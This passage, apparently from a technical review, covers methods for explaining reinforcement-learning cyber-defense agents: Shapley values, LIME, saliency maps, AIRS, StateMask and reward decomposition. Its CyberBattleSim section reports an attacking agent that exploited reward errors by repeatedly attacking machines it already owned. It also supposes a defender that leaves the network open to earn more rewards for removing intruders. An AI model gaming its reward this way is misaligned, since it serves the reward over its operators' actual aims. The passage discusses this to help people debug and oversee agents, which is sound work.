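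*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit for an action that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the full change in the output. An input that never changes the output must get zero, and two inputs that always add the same amount must get equal scores. If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another the rest of the time, its scores must be the matching weighted average.

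These conditions make the division of credit consistent, but the results can still surprise people. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament with two parties of 49 members and one of 2. Any two parties together form a majority, so all three have a Shapley value of one third. Similarly, a minor alert that tips the defender's decision can score as high as a serious one.

The main practical drawback of exact Shapley values is the number of policy runs. They need the policy's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, which means 8 runs for three inputs, 8,192 for the 13 hosts of CAGE 2 and about 4.5 quadrillion for its 52 bits. If the baseline averages over 200 recorded observations, the 8,192 combinations take about 1.6 million runs.

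| Method | Policy runs for n inputs | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Needs the network | Needs the network | Needs the network |
| Ablation | n + 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| LIME, weights halved per hidden input | One per copy (8 here) | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 0.475 | 0.300 | −0.025 |

Analysts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. They can draw random orders, which takes about 14,000 runs for 1,000 orders of 13 hosts with a single fixed baseline. They can also draw random sets of inputs, using the probabilities implied by the formula's weights, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. SHAP, a popular software package, includes Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted equation much as LIME does but chooses the weights so that the coefficients approach the Shapley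 values. Sampled scores vary from run to run, so an analyst should repeat the calculation before reporting that one input outranked another by a small margin.

### What an operator can do with the scores

The operator can use the scores to decide what evidence to check first, in this case the credential alert and then the database connection. The scores can also show that a policy relies on an input it shouldn't, or neglects one it should consider. A manager might have expected the defender to be much less likely to choose isolation during business hours, when it would interrupt an employee's work. In this example, revealing business hours never lowers the probability of isolation by more than 0.05, so the manager has a reason to ask how the defender would behave in other cases.

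Operators can't work out what the defender would do without an input by subtracting that input's Shapley value from the action's score. Suppose the credential alert turns out to be a sensor fault. Subtracting its Shapley value of 0.475 from the isolation score of 0.85 gives 0.375, but rerunning the policy with the alert hidden gives 0.20. The two results differ because the Shapley value is an average over six orders of revealing the inputs, and only the two that reveal the alert last measure the effect of hiding it alone. The tool should rerun the policy without the alert and show the result.

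Telling an operator that the alert accounts for 63 percent of the decision (0.475 of 0.75) would also be misleading, because the alert adds only 0.30 on its own. Another 0.20 is half of its joint effect with the database connection, and a small interaction with business hours subtracts 0.025. It would be more useful to tell the operator that the alert and the database connection together led the defender to favor isolation, and that neither would have done so alone. That explanation has to be based on the eight probabilities, because the three Shapley values alone don't support it.

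Each set of scores also covers only one action. The probabilities of isolating, monitoring and rebuilding sum to 1, so whatever an input adds to one action it takes from the others. The 0.475 that the alert adds to isolating might come almost entirely from monitoring or partly from rebuilding, and an operator who might monitor the workstation instead would want to know which.

Like the 0.85, the scores don't show that isolation is the right response. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes SHAP and LIME for explaining actions without affecting whether the defender may carry them out. It proposes building an interpretability score into training and into the check that lets an action run. Calculating SHAP or LIME scores doesn't by itself affect whether an action runs, but if the scores arrive in time, an organization can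 require an operator to read them before an isolation goes ahead.

### Behavior, value and performance

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that the same formula can explain an agent's behavior, predictions or performance, depending on what an analyst applies it to. Applying it to the policy's probabilities explains behavior, meaning why the agent favored this action. An analyst can instead explain a prediction by applying the formula to a value function, which is the agent's estimate of future reward. Neither result explains performance, meaning how much the input helped the agent do well.

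Their example for behavior is a driver at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The driver turns left when there is a road sign and right when there isn't. The sign deserves a lot of credit for the turn but none for the length of the trip. Similarly, suppose that isolating and rebuilding the workstation would stop the intruder equally well at the same cost, and the policy picks between them by the time of day. Time of day would then score highly for the choice of action but contribute nothing to the defense.

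Shapley values computed on the value function mislead in a different way. Beechey and colleagues built a small grid in which the best move is north from every square, so knowing the row can't improve the agent's play. Yet the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5 in the starting square, because it shows whether the agent is farther from the goal, where the estimated return is 8, or closer, where it is 9. The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that always draws against a perfect opponent has an estimated return of zero in every position, so every square on the board gets a Shapley value of zero, including the two that show it needs to block.

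The same could easily happen with a network defender. The value estimate probably falls when an attacker reaches an important server, so the input that indicates this will get a strong score, even if the defender would have taken the same action without it. An analyst who presents such scores as reasons for the action is mistaken, because they explain the value estimate.

Beechey and colleagues (2025) measure performance by hiding inputs from the policy whenever the agent is in the state under study, leaving them visible everywhere else, and computing the expected return. In their road example, a car that can see the arrow at the second junction earns 9, while one that has to guess earns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 4, so the arrow is worth up to 5 there. Applying this method to a cyber defender requires a simulator or a good model of the network.

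### Attribution applied to cyber defenders

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied ablation and SHAP to defenders for CAGE 2. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what these methods can do on a standard test. The defender had a controller that identified, within four time steps, which of two scripted attackers it faced, then handed control to a specialist policy. The analysis covered three groups of inputs: the attacker's access to each host, whether the attacker had scanned it, and whether the defender's previous action had succeeded.

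CAGE 2 gives only penalties, so the best possible score is zero. The specialist against the exploring attacker averaged about −18 with all its inputs, −45 without the scan information and −781 without the access information. For the two specialists against the direct attacker, hiding the result of the previous action roughly doubled the average penalty for one and tripled it for the other. Foley and colleagues report that SHAP ranked access first and scans second for every specialist, but in their own results one specialist's score fell most without the scan information, and its SHAP values for scans had the widest spread.

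These ablations measure performance over whole episodes, so they don't explain any single action. Foley and colleagues also describe their SHAP values as effects on the reward and don't report a baseline. An operator couldn't use these results to understand why the defender restored a particular host at a particular moment.

Foley and colleagues wanted to learn whether the agents were defending the network or had found some unintended way to score well. They took the importance of access information as a sign that the agents are "aware" of the need to remove attackers, but this is weak evidence. The reward penalizes the defender for every host on which the attacker has administrator access, so an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward might rely on the same information. To tell the two apart, an engineer would have to build a situation in which defending the network and collecting the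 reward require different actions.

In *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks*, Shah, Farooq and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO defender for a simulated network of vehicles and roadside stations. The defender can monitor, raise an alert, throttle traffic or isolate a vehicle. Its policy receives traffic data and a running estimate of whether the attacker is inactive, probing, attacking or evading detection. Shah and colleagues explained the trained policy with three methods across 80 test cases. They applied Kernel SHAP to the logits, with 200 background samples as the baseline, and fitted LIME equations with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The third method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at a hidden layer of the network instead of at its inputs.

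SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM all showed that the estimates of the attacker's intent influenced the defender's actions. In SHAP, the estimate for probing made the largest positive contribution during reconnaissance, and the estimate for evasion made a strong negative contribution while the attacker was hiding. LIME linked the probing estimate to alerts and throttling. In Grad-CAM, the estimates were about as active as the traffic data in the new defender, and about half as active in a PPO defender that used ordinary probabilities for the attacker's intent.

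There are good reasons to be careful with these findings. The paper prints SHAP values such as +19,248 and −252,899, which can't be right as contributions to a logit, because a difference of 10 between two logits already means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The commas may be decimal points, but even −252.899 would be enormous. Shah and colleagues also report from LIME that isolation "requires agreement" between the estimates and the traffic data. LIME's weighted sum can't establish this, because it has no term for two inputs acting together. They use the explanations to account for the defender's steadier performance, but the variance in damage falls from 12 to 6 in the tables and from 37.054 to 3.636 in the discussion.

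Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the analyses don't prove causality. The agreement among the three methods is limited evidence because none of them tested what the defender would do if the estimate changed while the attacker's behavior stayed the same. The study's best evidence that the estimates matter is its performance comparison. A PPO defender without them suffered average damage of 52, compared with 36 for the one that used ordinary probabilities and 28 for the new method. But this comparison doesn't explain why the defender isolated a given vehicle.

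An attribution can also easily explain the wrong component. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for networks of medical devices in which a classifier labels the traffic and a PPO agent then allows it, isolates it or redirects it to a honeypot. The abstract reports that SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and a counterfactual method show the classifier focusing on meaningful traffic features, and it treats this as evidence for each defense decision. But the agent receives a seven-number summary that includes the classifier's confidence and an anomaly score, so explaining the label doesn't explain why the agent chose isolation over the honeypot. An operator would need one attribution for the agent's choice and another for whichever number in the summary mattered most.

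### Common failures and how to reduce them

Hiding inputs can create observations that never occur. If the analyst fills in each hidden value from an unrelated recording, the result may be a workstation that is switched off but has an open database connection. Training included no such case, so the policy's output there means very little. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier work on reinforcement learning had applied the SHAP package directly to policies and value functions, and that the package at that time treated inputs as independent. The analyst can avoid this problem by filling in hidden values only from recordings that match the revealed ones. This takes a lot of recordings, and a security team may have very few that contain a credential alert. Where matching recordings are scarce, the analyst can at least discard impossible combinations and hide inputs together when they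 can't vary separately.

When inputs are correlated, as they usually are in security data, filling in from matching recordings can give credit to inputs that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues consider a car that meets just two signs, each with an arrow and a distance. Suppose the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. If hiding the arrow makes the car guess, the arrow gets all the credit at the first junction (0.5) and the distance gets none. If the analyst instead fills in from matching recordings, each gets 0.25, because either one is enough to identify the junction and so predict the turn. Beechey and colleagues still prefer matching recordings, because a network seldom ignores an input completely and its response to an impossible input is hard to interpret. But for an operator who wants to know which sensor the policy relies on, the 0.25 for distance is wrong.

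Correlation can also hide an important event. If three security products report the same password theft, the alert's 0.475 might split into three scores of about 0.16, each well below the database connection's 0.300. The analyst can largely avoid this by grouping the three alerts into one input before she starts. Grouping also reduces the number of policy runs, so it's usually the first thing to try.

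The choice of baseline can change the scores even when every combination is realistic. If the analyst draws her recordings from past incidents instead of ordinary days, and the policy's average probability of isolation in those incidents is 0.60, the three inputs' scores add up to only 0.25. The credential alert may score close to zero because almost every incident had one. Both sets of scores could be correct. Ordinary days suit an operator who asks why the policy isolated the workstation at all, while past incidents suit one who asks why it isolated this workstation when similar cases led only to monitoring. The analyst should choose the baseline that fits the operator's question and store it with the scores.

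A fixed placeholder is the riskiest baseline because a policy can't be expected to treat it as missing information unless its training included such cases. In CAGE 2, two bits per host record the attacker's access as none, user or administrator. If an analyst tries to remove that information by entering the code for "none", the input falsely indicates that the host is safe.

Some inputs mean nothing to an operator. The industrial defender from KTH chooses actions from a compressed summary of 500 guesses about the network, and a high score for the fourth number in that summary would not help an operator. Instead of scoring these numbers, an analyst can change the underlying event, for example by removing one login from the raw logs, recomputing everything that depends on it and rerunning the policy. If the summary carries information from earlier time steps, the analyst also needs attribution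 over time to find when the important event happened. Someone who controls the inputs or the model may also be able to manipulate attributions to hide what drives the action.

Even when attribution scores are accurate, people may make up a story to explain them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. These maps are made by computing gradients, by blurring a small region and measuring the change in the output, or by masking whole objects. The paper collects 46 claims based on such maps from 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

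Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by altering the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the maps highlight the area around a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for the gap. When the researchers moved the wall sideways, the highlighted area didn't reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing that score in various ways hurt the agent's play to different degrees, while the maps stayed nearly the same. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies that came close to the player, but the researchers found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the maps highlighted it.

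Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain it on their own. Their experiments used agents that play from images. An input called "credential alert" is less open to interpretation than a patch of pixels, but a security analyst could still read too much into its score. If the alert and the database connection both score high, she might write that the defender "recognized an intruder moving toward the customer records", which the scores don't show.

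The analyst can test the story by turning it into a prediction and changing the network instead of the policy's inputs. If the defender has learned to recognize that kind of movement, then in an emulated copy of the network it should also favor isolation when the same attack starts from a different workstation and targets a different database. It should be much less likely to isolate when the same alert and connection occur in an order that makes no sense for an attack. If it isolates only the original workstation, the analyst should suspect that the policy has learned something specific to that machine.

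## Finding the steps that decided an attack's outcome

Suppose the defender isolates the workstation at step 5 of the attack, but the intruder still reaches the customer records. An analyst scores the policy's inputs at step 5 and finds that the credential alert and the database connection drove the isolation. Those scores can be accurate without explaining the loss, because isolating the workstation at step 5 was sensible but came too late to make much difference. The defender had received the alert at step 3 but kept monitoring, and over the next two steps the intruder copied an administrator's password and logged in from a second machine.

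Input scores for step 3 would explain why the defender chose to monitor, but they wouldn't show that step 3 mattered more than the dozens of other steps at which it also monitored. To find that out, the analyst would have to change the action at step 3, rerun the rest of the attack and compare the results. An episode (one run from the start of an attack to its end or a time limit) can have a hundred steps or more, and she can't rerun a real attack at all. Several methods are designed to estimate how much each step mattered from recordings or simulations.

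### Predicting the outcome from the steps

One approach trains a second model to predict an episode's final reward, then examines which steps the prediction depends on. *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds such a model for security applications. The model needs the states the agent visited and its final reward, but not the agent's weights or action values.

The simplest model of this kind would shrink each state to one number, multiply it by a fixed weight and add up the results. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too crude, because it ignores the order of events and gives step 20 the same weight in every episode. AIRS uses neural networks instead:

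r = θ(x₀)g(x₀) + θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b

A recurrent network reads the states one at a time and carries a memory forward, so the code x it produces for each state also reflects earlier ones. The network g reduces x to a single number. The network θ uses x to give the step a weight, which can therefore differ between episodes. Multiplying each step's number by its weight, summing the products and adding a constant b gives the predicted reward r. Training adjusts all three networks until the predictions match the recorded rewards, with a small penalty that keeps the weights similar for similar episodes.

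AIRS then discards the steps whose states have little correlation with the final reward, and scores each remaining step by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. In this invented four-step episode, b is zero and no steps are discarded:

| Step | Action | Weight θ | Number g | Contribution θ × g | AIRS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Monitor | 1.5 | −2.0 | −3.00 | 1.5 |
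| 3 | Isolate | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.09 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Rebuild | 0.3 | −4.0 | −1.20 | 0.3 |

The predicted reward is −4.31, and step 2 contributes the most to it and has the highest score. But step 3 has the second-highest score although it adds almost nothing to the total, while step 4 lowers the total by 1.2 and ranks third. The weight measures how much the predicted reward would change if g changed at that step, so a high score shows that the prediction is sensitive to g at that step, but not whether the step helped or hurt.

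*EDGE*, an earlier method published by Guo, Wu and colleagues in 2021, has a more basic problem for network defense, because its standard form gives each time step a fixed weight across all episodes. It also predicts the final reward from whole episodes, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws on similarities between steps and between episodes, followed by a weighted sum. The fixed weights show which steps usually matter, such as step 30. This works in games that start in much the same way every time. In Pong, forcing random actions at the 30 most important steps cut an agent's win rate by about 65 percentage points. But an intruder can arrive at any hour, so step 30 of one attack may have nothing in common with step 30 of another.

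AIRS doesn't use fixed weights, but its filter keeps the same continuous stretch of every episode, half the episode's length. If the deciding moment falls outside that stretch, its score is zero. The filter is also necessary, because fidelity dropped quickly without it in both applications where Yu and colleagues varied the filter's length.

### Randomizing the chosen step

To test whether a highly scored step really mattered, Yu and colleagues replayed the episode up to that step, replaced the agent's action with a random one, and let the agent carry on from there. They did the same at a randomly chosen step. Their measure, the relative reward difference, is

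RRD = |R_select − R_origin| / |R_random − R_origin|

where R_origin is the original reward, R_select is the reward after randomizing the chosen step and R_random is the reward after randomizing a random one. If the first change averages 300 and the second 100, the RRD is 3. A value of 1 means that the method did no better than picking steps blindly.

AIRS had the highest RRD in all five test settings, which were driving, malware that alters itself to escape detection, cryptocurrency mining and two simulated networks. On one of the networks, its lead was very small. Randomizing the step AIRS chose changed the reward by 1,539 on average, compared with 1,444 for an arbitrary step, which gives an RRD of 1.07. An analyst would therefore learn little more there from AIRS than from looking at a random step in the recording. For the next best method, the change was 1,491, although Yu and colleagues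 describe the change for AIRS as much higher than the alternatives'. Five of the seven competing methods had an RRD below 1 on this network.

The measure also weakened when they randomized more steps at once. When they randomized six steps of a mining episode or 30 percent of a drive, every method fell below 1, probably because a long run of random actions ruins an episode wherever it occurs. So this kind of test supports claims about one step or a short run of steps, but it can't confirm that a defender lost the network through a slow series of small mistakes.

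Replacing an action with a random one can do harm when the agent is a defender, because the random action could wipe a healthy server. This is mostly not a problem for the attacking agents in these tests, whose random moves often just fail. In CAGE 2, replacing "do nothing" with a random action would often reduce reward even when little is happening, so uneventful steps could look important. It would be better to replace isolation with an alternative an operator would consider, such as monitoring, and measure the difference.

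### The cost of an explanation

The tests on the other network, a chain of machines that an attacker must take one after another, give a good idea of the computing time. Each method explained 500 episodes:

| Method | Training (seconds) | Explaining (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS | 174 | 20 | 194 |
| Plain gradients | 156 | 35 | 191 |
| Integrated gradients | 156 | 168 | 324 |
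| Highlights | None | 390 | 390 |
| Randomizing every step | None | 7,690 | 7,690 |

Plain gradients and integrated gradients both explain a recurrent network that predicts the reward. Integrated gradients takes longer because it averages the gradients at many points between a baseline and the real input. Highlights, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, instead scores a state by the difference between the values of its best and worst actions. AIRS's total is no better than that of plain gradients, but once trained, AIRS explains an episode in about 0.04 seconds.

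For a security team with one incident to review, the method in the last row of the table would take only about 15 seconds (7,690 seconds for 500 episodes), and the answer would come from actual reruns instead of a model's estimate. Yu and colleagues reject this method as far too slow, but on these figures AIRS takes less total time only from about the twelfth episode. Reruns would take much longer on an emulated network like the one Du and Kiekintveld used, where each step takes five seconds. Replaying a 100-step attack there once for each of its steps would take about 14 hours.

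Replaying an incident requires a copy of the network and a believable simulated attacker. AIRS can score a recorded incident without replaying it, but it must first learn from many episodes with known rewards. A security operations center won't have many recorded intrusions, so most of those episodes would probably come from a simulator, which needs the same two things. AIRS's weights would then reflect the simulator's attackers, who may behave quite differently from the real attacker.

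### Two reward errors in CyberBattleSim

Yu and colleagues' most useful result came from an explanation that made no sense at first. They examined an attacking agent on two networks in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator. On the chain network, the agent earned 100 points for each new machine and 5,000 for taking them all. The second network had random connections and vulnerabilities, and each machine was worth 10 to 100 points.

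In one failed attack, the agent got stuck attacking machines it already controlled instead of looking for new ones. AIRS gave its highest score to a step in the middle of the episode where nothing notable seemed to happen. When the researchers replaced that single action with a random one, the agent went on to capture the whole network.

They traced this behavior to two errors in the reward. The simulator left the time cost of actions out of the total, so wasting steps was free. It also paid the agent for attacks between two machines it already owned. The researchers corrected each error separately and then both together, trained a new agent each time, and averaged its attack success rate over 500 runs:

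| Reward | Chain network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Payment for owned machines removed | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

Adding the time penalty produced nearly all the gain on the random network. Removing only the improper reward made the agent slightly worse there, possibly because it left so few rewarded actions that the agent had little to learn from. Microsoft acknowledged the findings and labeled them as enhancements to the simulator.

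AIRS showed the researchers where to look, and they identified the errors themselves by rerunning the episode and reading the reward code. They didn't compare AIRS with a developer simply reading through failed episodes, who might also have noticed forty repeated attacks on the same machine. Still, the case shows how a step-level explanation can lead to a fault that input scores would probably miss, because at each step the stuck agent was choosing an action that its reward had taught it to value. A defender rewarded for every intruder it removed might similarly learn to leave the network open so that it had more intruders to remove.

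A highly scored step isn't necessarily a mistake, however. In the mining application, Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often and made the agent act differently in each. Reward rose in two of them and fell in the other three, where the agent's original action had been better than the replacement.

These results may not carry over to operators of a defender, because the network agent was an attacker and researchers used the explanations to debug it. AIRS handles only single agents, not teams of defenders like those in CAGE 4. An organization that retrains its policy must also retrain the explainer, although that took only a few minutes here. Yu and colleagues ran no user study and left it to later work to test how useful people would find the explanations.

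### Scoring a moment before anyone acts

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores the current state by itself, so an operator who has a minute to approve an isolation doesn't have to wait for the final reward. The method trains a second agent, the mask, while the original policy stays fixed. At each step, the mask either lets the policy's action through or replaces it with a random one. It learns to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the expected total reward the same, so the states where it lets the policy's action through are the critical ones.

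In Pong, the agent can move its paddle anywhere while the ball travels toward the opponent, so the mask randomizes those steps. When the ball comes back, one wrong move loses the point. Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' by 5 percent on average and 15 percent at most. Cheng and colleagues also ran a randomization test similar to the one for AIRS, in which StateMask had higher fidelity than EDGE and two value-based methods in every game.

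In a user study, 41 people watched videos of a simulated penalty shootout and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. For a strong agent, 71 percent chose StateMask's explanation, and for a weaker one, 59 percent did. The study measured how plausible the explanations seemed. The participants weren't security analysts and didn't have to make any decision with the explanation.

None of the ten games resembles a computer network. Training the mask involves taking thousands of random actions, which would be unacceptable on a working network, so the method also needs a simulator. Cheng and colleagues note that the mask can miss important states whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

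Highlights can also run before an action, and it needs no mask or simulator if the defender already computes action values. But its gap between the best and worst action can mislead an operator for the same reason that random actions can. Here are two invented moments:

| Moment | Monitor | Isolate | Rebuild | Best minus worst | Isolate minus monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder likely | −3.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
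| Quiet afternoon | +0.3 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 1.8 | −1.0 |

Highlights gives both moments the same importance, although on the quiet afternoon the defender only has to avoid rebuilding a healthy machine. An operator deciding whether to isolate a machine needs the last column of the table. Yu and colleagues criticize value-based methods because action values describe the reward an agent can expect on average, not what happened in a particular episode. That criticism is fair when someone is reviewing an incident, but before the action is taken, only the expected reward is available.

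### Reading the record of events

Reviewers can answer some questions about an episode by looking at what each action changed, without scoring every step. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) does this for two open-source defenders from the CAGE 2 competition. It simplifies the long lists of states and actions, then tracks important events, such as an attacker gaining a foothold on a host and the defender clearing it.

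Comparing the state before and after each action shows whether the action achieved anything. Claypoole and colleagues found that the defenders often used Remove, which tries to end an intruder's session on a host, without effect. The defenders also restored hosts when a milder action would have been enough. Records of these states also show how long intruders kept their footholds and how often decoys stopped an attack.

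This is probably the easiest kind of explanation for a person to use. "The defender tried to remove the intruder at step 6, the attempt failed, and it restored the machine at step 7" resembles the timelines that analysts asked for in interviews. This kind of explanation also shows when a defender restores machines unnecessarily, which can be missed if its total score is good. But it doesn't explain why the policy chose Remove, and a list of events doesn't establish which of them decided the outcome.

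The main obstacle is that the analysis relies on the simulator's table of who really controls each host, which neither the defender nor the operator has during an attack. After a real incident, investigators can rebuild part of the table from logs and disk images, and they could then mark which of the defender's actions had worked. Gaps in the logs would prevent them from judging some actions.

A policy's training history can explain behavior that recurs across many episodes. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, recorded attacking agents in CyberBattleSim during training. They split each attack into an early and a late phase at the point where the agent controlled half the network. They also tracked the average value the agent assigned to each action throughout training, and the experiences that produced the largest errors in the Q-learning update.

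On chain networks of 22 and 100 machines, the agent favored cracking a password vault by training episode 35. On a network of 500, it favored probing for Windows machines by episode 40. On the two larger networks, learning was less stable and the final reward was lower when the agent relearned more often from its most surprising experiences, a common technique that many developers expect to speed up learning. The reward curves showed the poor result, and the error records suggested that it happened because the agent kept returning to experiences whose errors stayed large.

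The comparison of phases is less convincing. Goel and colleagues report higher cumulative reward in the late phase on every network and interpret this as a shift from exploring to exploiting. But cumulative reward tends to grow as an attacker captures more machines, so the late phase would probably have a higher cumulative reward even if the agent's strategy never changed.

Goel and colleagues aimed the work at developers. They expect it to extend to defenders, but they tested only single attacking agents in simulation and did not validate it with practitioners. An engineer might use such records to find out when a defender began isolating the same server every Friday, but an operator couldn't tell from them whether to allow the isolation this Friday.

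### During the attack and in review

The methods differ mainly in what has to exist before they can produce an answer:

| Method | What it requires | Use before an action runs | Use in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Action values | Yes | Yes, but it explains expected reward |
| StateMask | A simulator in which to train the mask | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| AIRS | Many episodes with known rewards | Untested | Yes |
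| EDGE | Many episodes with known rewards | No | Yes, mainly for patterns across episodes |
| Event tracking | A record of who controlled each host | No | Yes |
| Training records | Logs from the policy's training | No | Yes, for developers |

AIRS is a borderline case. Its recurrent network carries information forward, so an engineer could compute a weight for the current step during an attack. But that weight would be based on the states so far, not the proposed action, and the engineer couldn't yet rank it against later steps.

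A live score from StateMask could help decide which actions need a person's approval. The learned policies that Nyberg and colleagues tested waited on most steps, and an operator has no reason to review every step. A high score would be a reason to ask for approval, but a low score is weaker grounds for skipping it, because the mask learns importance from the reward alone. If the reward includes the same small penalty for isolating any workstation, the mask may give a low score to isolating a hospital pharmacist's computer, even if that disrupts the pharmacy.

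Reviewers should judge a decision on the evidence available when it was made. Otherwise, hindsight could easily lead a manager to blame the defender, or the operator who let it wait, for a reasonable choice. Suppose a rerun shows that isolating the workstation at step 3 would have saved the customer records. If the evidence at step 3 indicated only a 10 percent chance of compromise, waiting was still the better choice under the rewards in the earlier restoring example. Reviewers need the observation saved at step 3 to check this.

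## Explaining actions through interpretable rewards

Whether the defender was right to wait at step 3 depends partly on how heavily its reward penalizes a compromised machine compared with an employee who can't work. Attribution scores for inputs or time steps don't include that trade-off, so an operator has to get it from the reward.

Researchers use rewards to explain agents in three ways. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of an existing reward separate during training. If nobody has written a suitable reward, an algorithm can learn a readable one from people's judgments or decisions. Researchers can also reward the defender for behavior that is easy to explain, although this doesn't make the rest of the reward more readable.

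### Splitting the reward into named parts

Suppose an engineer writes the workstation defender's reward as the sum of three parts. The security part is negative while an intruder controls a machine, the availability part is negative while employees can't work, and the action cost covers staff time and computing. In symbols, with c standing for a part,

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The return is a sum of rewards, so the action values split in the same way:

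Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is the action value for part c alone. Here are some invented values for the workstation:

| Action | Security | Availability | Action cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Monitor | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Rebuild | −1 | −6 | −2 | −9 |

An operator who saw only the totals would learn that isolation has the best one, by 3 points over each alternative. The separate parts of the reward also show why. Monitoring would let the employee keep working but give the intruder much more freedom, and rebuilding would be slightly safer than isolation but interrupt the employee's work for longer.

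The −9 for monitoring is easy to misread because it applies only if the defender monitors for one step and then returns to its own policy, which might isolate the workstation five seconds later. An operator who blocks isolation for the rest of the day should probably expect a worse result. The split also doesn't show when the penalties will occur. Saulières describes a 2024 method in which the agent predicts each of its next n rewards, which could show an operator whether the disruption would come immediately or later.

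### Training the separate values

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted Q-learning to produce such values. Their neural network has a separate output, or head, for each part, and the heads can share the network's early layers. After each step, the agent receives one reward per part, and training moves each head's estimate toward

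r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state s′. Every head uses the same a⁺, even when another action would be better for its own part.

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), doesn't coordinate the heads. It trains each head as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that head's part of the reward. Suppose the next state is the workstation decision in the table. The security head would use its value for rebuilding, −1, while the availability and action-cost heads would both use their values for monitoring, 0. These add up to −1, but the best available action is worth −6. A defender trained this way would badly underestimate how harmful it is to reach this state, because its estimate combines the security of rebuilding with the lack of disruption from monitoring, and no single action provides both.

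Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this problem in a small grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs, where they could calculate the correct values. An HRA agent reached the square below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The cause was visible in its separate values, which predicted reward from both the treasure and some gold, although taking the treasure ends the episode. The agent whose heads shared the next action learned the best route, and its values nearly matched the correct ones.

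Another option is to update every head with the action the agent actually takes next. But agents take some random actions during training to explore, so the values would describe a defender that sometimes wipes a healthy server at random. Exploring less doesn't solve this, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn their values, and an operator who asks "why not monitor?" needs an accurate value for monitoring.

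Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the values converge to the correct ones when all heads share the next action, but the proof covers tables of values, not neural networks. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that HRA learned about as well as an undivided reward in a driving simulation, but Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that HRA's parts can be wrong even when their sum leads to good actions.

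Engineers can catch some errors by checking for positive values in parts that consist only of penalties, which should never have them. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA gave huge positive values to penalties such as the one for high speed, an error nobody would have noticed in the totals. They traced it to the training software, which produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified.

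### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

To explain why the defender prefers one action to another, an engineer subtracts their values part by part:

| Comparison | Security | Availability | Action cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate minus monitor | +7 | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| Isolate minus rebuild | −1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |

An operator can take in a reward with three parts at a glance, but some rewards have more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. To find this set, the software adds up the disadvantages, then adds up the advantages, largest first, until their total is greater.

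Compared with monitoring, isolation has disadvantages totaling 4 (3 + 1). Its security advantage of 7 exceeds that total, so security alone is a sufficient reason to choose it. Compared with rebuilding, isolation has a disadvantage of 1. Its availability advantage of 3 exceeds that, so availability alone is sufficient. The action-cost advantage would not be sufficient, because it equals the disadvantage and the definition requires it to be greater.

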